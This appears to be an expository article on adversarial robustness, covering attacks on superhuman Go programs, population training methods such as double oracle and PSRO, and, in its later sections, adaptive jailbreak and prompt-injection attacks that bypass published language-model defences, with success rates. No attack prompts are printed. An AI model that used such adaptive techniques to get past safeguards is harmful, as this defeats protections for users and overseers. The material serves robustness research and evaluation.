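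One attacker is also not enough to test every defender. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) trained six defences for reinforcement-learning agents and tested each against 432 attackers that differed only in their training settings. The strongest 5% of attackers against one defence overlapped little with the strongest 5% against another.

A program can do well against ordinary opponents and still be highly exploitable. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) estimated the exploitability of leading poker programs, including the second- and third-placed entrants in that year's computer poker competition. All of them were more exploitable than a player who folds every hand. Such a player loses an average of 0.75 big blinds (the larger forced bet) per hand, while the programs that grouped similar cards to simplify the game could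 lose more than 3.

### Why Go is a clean test

If a Go program is highly exploitable, the reason can't be that the game isn't zero-sum. Go has two players, one wins exactly when the other loses, and the program trains on the same result that decides real games. The attacker can only make legal moves. A perfect player would also do well against everyone, so a program doesn't have to give up ordinary strength to be robust.

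Suppose an attacker plays each colour equally often and wins 97% of its games against a program. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the program averages −0.94 in a game whose value is 0. Its exploitability is therefore at least 0.94, out of a maximum of 1.

Exploitability is a crude measure in such games, however. Go has no randomness or hidden information, so a program that always plays the same way is maximally exploitable if one line of play beats it as Black and another beats it as White. A program that always resigns is equally exploitable. Researchers therefore also report how much computation they needed to find the attack.

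### Beating a superhuman program

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns by self-play and is much stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against a frozen copy of it. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. Each attacker learned only from its own moves, and when it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. To avoid the problem seen in chess, training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the attacker started to win.

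The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo had used. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. KataGo had trained under those rules, but the wins could still be dismissed as a technicality, so Wang and colleagues patched KataGo to prevent it from passing while that might still affect the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 test games.

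A second attacker, trained against the patched program, lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo usually predicts a win with over 99% confidence until shortly before the capture. Against the unpatched program, this attacker won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. At ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

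Amateurs beat the attacker at Go. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the ring strategy from the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

The ring attack also shows why self-play doesn't reliably reveal which attacks a defender must handle. In the D1/D2 game, a minimax attacker avoids a2 and a3 because they are mistakes. KataGo's training opponent, a copy of itself, didn't use the ring attack either, but presumably only because it hadn't learned it.

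### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of removing the weakness.

KataGo's developers had already tried the first. From December 2022, they started a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions with a ring attack under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but further training made it effective again. Tseng and colleagues also found a different attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The developers added examples of the newer attacks to the training data in February 2024, but another ring attacker still beat the network released that May.

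The second defence was adversarial training in nine rounds:

1. Train the defender until its win rate against the latest attacker stops improving. It plays 18% of its games against a frozen copy of that attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary skill.
2. Freeze the defender and continue training the attacker until it wins most games or uses up its computing budget.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's convolutional network caused its vulnerability.

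The table gives each attacker's total training computation as a share of the defender's. Search is the number of positions the defender examines per move.

| Defender | Search | Attacker | Attacker's compute | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | Original ring attack | 10% | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | Retrained ring attack | 13% | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Two-stone gift | 6% | 91% |
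| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Retrained ring attack | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | Retrained ring attack | 9% | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Retrained ring attack | 9% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | 4,096 | Ninth-round attacker | 26% | 59% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | Ninth-round attacker | 26% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | 512 | Newly trained attacker | 5% | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Retrained ring attack | 467% | 78% |

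The last attacker's compute looks high because the transformer program had little training and the figure includes the original attacker's training. The extra training against the transformer took less compute than training the transformer did.

Over the nine rounds of training, each defender learned to beat the attackers it had met in over 95% of games when it searched 256 positions per move. The new attacker that won 81% of games at 512 positions per move won only 4% at 4,096. But the final defender was weaker than the original KataGo at ordinary Go, losing 66% of their games at equal search. Robustness and strength needn't conflict in theory, but this training procedure gave up some strength to gain robustness.

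A minimax player can lose up to half its games, so the win rates of 47% and 42% don't strictly prove that those defenders fall short of minimax. But it would be odd for a near-perfect player to lose so often to an opponent that plays ordinary Go badly. All the other win rates in the table are above half.

In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks used 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest that finding varied attacks with less computation might eventually make full robustness possible. Since then, nobody seems to have published a Go program that withstands newly trained attackers.

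These defenders are far from equally safe. The attackers' success also varied between versions of the same program. Wang and colleagues found that an attack that worked on the latest KataGo network also worked on one from about a quarter of the way through its training, but not on a much earlier one.

### Strategies that beat each other in a circle

Wang and colleagues' attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and human amateurs beat the attacker. This relation is non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors. A single rating scale can't represent it, so a program can have the highest rating and still lose to a player near the bottom.

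*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposed that games such as Go and StarCraft have many such cycles among middling players and few among very weak or very strong ones. *JiangJun* (2023) found this pattern across player ratings in over 10,000 online games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

This made it reasonable to hope that cycles would disappear from self-play once a program became strong enough. The Go results undermine that hope, though they don't quite contradict the spinning-top picture. That picture describes cycles among players of similar strength, whereas in the ring attack an opponent that loses to amateurs beats a superhuman program. Records of human games would be unlikely to contain such a strategy, because it loses against people.

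### Double oracle

Population methods try to deal with cycles by training against a collection of opponents instead of the latest one. The double oracle algorithm is the cleanest version. Each player starts with one strategy, and every round has three steps:

1. Solve the small matrix game in which the players may use only the strategies collected so far.
2. For each player, find a best response, from the full game, to the opponent's mixture in that solution.
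3. Add these best responses to the collections. Stop when neither earns more than the current solution.

If both players start with only rock, the best response is paper, so both add it to their options. Paper wins the game between rock and paper, and the best response to it is scissors, so they add that too. With all three available, the solution is to mix them equally. No response improves on that, so the algorithm stops.

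The algorithm always reaches an exact equilibrium in a finite game, because there are finitely many pure strategies and every round except the last adds at least one. But this guarantee may not be much use, because the algorithm may have to add nearly every strategy first, as it did here.

Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, show that this can happen even when the equilibrium is very simple. In their game, each player names a whole number from 0 to *n* − 1. The player with the larger number wins one point, or two points if it is larger by exactly one. In equilibrium, both players name *n* − 1. But if the opponent never goes above 50, the best response is never above 51, so the largest number in the collections rises by at most one per round. If the players enter the number as 20 binary digits, *n* is about a million. From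 random starting numbers, the algorithm then needs hundreds of thousands of rounds on average, even though the game can be described with a few dozen game states.

Such games may not be typical. Zhang and Sandholm report that tens or hundreds of rounds usually produce strong play in practice, even in very large games.

### Population methods with neural networks

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, adapted double oracle to neural networks as policy-space response oracles (PSRO). In each round, PSRO uses reinforcement learning to train a new network for each player against a mixture of the opponent's earlier networks. It then adds the new networks to each player's collection, simulates games to estimate the missing payoffs, and computes the next mixture with a chosen rule. PSRO is an approximate form of double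 oracle if the rule picks an equilibrium of the game restricted to the collected networks, and a form of fictitious play if the rule weights those networks equally.

Double oracle's guarantee depends on exact best responses, so it doesn't hold when reinforcement learning only approximates them. When the learner fails to find a better response, the collection may be at equilibrium, or the learner may have missed an attack. Developers of large systems also stop long before the process would finish. Exploitability can rise from one round to the next, so they may stop with a defender that is more exploitable than an earlier one. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) gives a version of double oracle whose exploitability never rises. In each round, a player picks the mixture of its own collected strategies that does best against every strategy the opponent could use, including those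 not yet collected. Adding strategies to the collection can't make that worst case worse. The neural-network version of this method has no such guarantee, but its exploitability tended not to rise in experiments.

Lanctot and colleagues also warn that responses to equilibrium mixtures may fail in parts of the game that no equilibrium reaches. Double oracle therefore leaves the same choices open as a linear program does. To limit such failures, they give every earlier network at least a small chance of being the opponent, so the learner also trains against strategies that an equilibrium would leave out.

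AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program that DeepMind published in 2019, used a looser scheme called a league. Its main players trained against themselves and against frozen copies of past players, with more games against those that often beat them. Separate exploiter players, like the attackers in the Go experiments, trained only to find weaknesses in the main players or in the league as a whole. Frozen copies of all these players joined the league at intervals. No theorem guarantees that such a league approaches equilibrium.

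Population methods have done poorly in the most careful comparison so far. Rudolph and colleagues trained networks 7,000 times on their five games and measured exact exploitability. PSRO and methods based on fictitious play and counterfactual regret minimization did no better than well-tuned policy-gradient methods, which use self-play to shift a network towards actions that bring higher reward. The best results came with an entropy bonus of 0.05 to 0.2, whereas common software packages use 0.01 or less by default. Older comparisons may therefore have underrated simple self-play by using too small an entropy bonus.

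Rudolph and colleagues tested only one method from each of the three families, for 10 million steps, and four of the five games are similar. In one game, whether PSRO found an exact equilibrium depended on the random seed, even with the same settings.

Even the better methods produced networks that played well short of minimax. After 10 million steps, magnetic mirror descent had an estimated exploitability of about 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe, where a win counts as 1. A solver that stored each decision in a table reached 0.0004. The networks were still improving when training stopped, so the short training may explain part of this gap.

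### Language-model defences under adaptive attack

Researchers often test language-model defences on a fixed list of prompts that worked on other models. This resembles testing KataGo only against the original ring attacker. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Some of these defences aim to stop jailbreaks, in which users seek harmful answers, and others aim to stop prompt injections, in which text from a third party, such as an email, redirects the model.

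The papers that introduced these defences mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two defences that add or repeat instructions in the prompt let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks but over 95% of adaptive ones. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of four filters that screen text for attacks let through 71% of adaptive attacks.

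Even these rates are lower bounds. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 human participants. On a selected subset of tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while for each test at least one participant succeeded.

More recent models show the same gap. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) tested defences for the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on harmful requests from HarmBench. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded. X-Teaming and AutoDAN-Turbo are automated attackers that revise their prompts based on the defended model's replies.

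| Defence | Fixed prompts | X-Teaming | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6 | 50.0 | 98.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8.2 | 39.9 | 97.9 |
| SafeHarbor | 9.6 | 35.2 | 93.4 |
| Self-Evolving Defense | 3.1 | 7.8 | 17.8 |

Le and colleagues designed the last defence, which writes a new rule whenever a judge model detects a successful attack. It then adds relevant rules to later prompts. Its strategy changes as it writes rules, so a frozen copy wouldn't fully represent it. The attackers had a limited number of queries, and an attacker with more might do better.

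Nobody knows the value of this game, so attack success rates like these can't be converted directly into exploitability, as win rates in Go can. If only harmful answers counted, refusing every request would be minimax, and any attack success rate above zero would be exploitability. When helpfulness counts too, the lowest attack success rate a useful model could achieve is unknown. But a defence that barely improves on having none, as Llama Guard 3 does against AutoDAN-Turbo, is unlikely to be close to that minimum.

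### When the attack belongs to a different game

A developer could object that many of these attacks break rules that the defence assumed. The minimax guarantee covers only the attacks in the game. If an evaluator adds new ones, the game's value to the defender can stay the same or fall, and a strategy that was minimax before may do arbitrarily badly. A defender that fails the new test may therefore still be minimax in the game it was trained on.

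This fairly describes several defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. Three of the 12, including MetaSecAlign, were trained on attacks prepared in advance, so training never searched for the defender's current weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues note that adversarial training with such a search has given image classifiers meaningful robustness, but only to the kinds of attack used in training. AdvGame, which does train against a changing attacker, shows a similar limit. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* reports that AdvGame cut the success rate of PAIR, which writes readable prompts as AdvGame's own attacker does, from 45% to 7%. The success rate of GCG, which need not produce readable text, fell only from 62% to 25%.

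The objection doesn't work for Go, because KataGo lost at the game it had trained to play. The attackers made only legal moves, under rules that KataGo had trained with. They had access to KataGo's network, but the minimax guarantee holds even against an opponent with that access.

An evaluator can separate the two explanations by repeating the Go experiment with a language model. The evaluator would freeze the trained defender and train a new attacker under exactly the original rules and rewards. If the new attacker succeeds, the original training didn't solve its own game. If only attacks from outside those rules succeed, the developer needs to train on a larger game that includes them.
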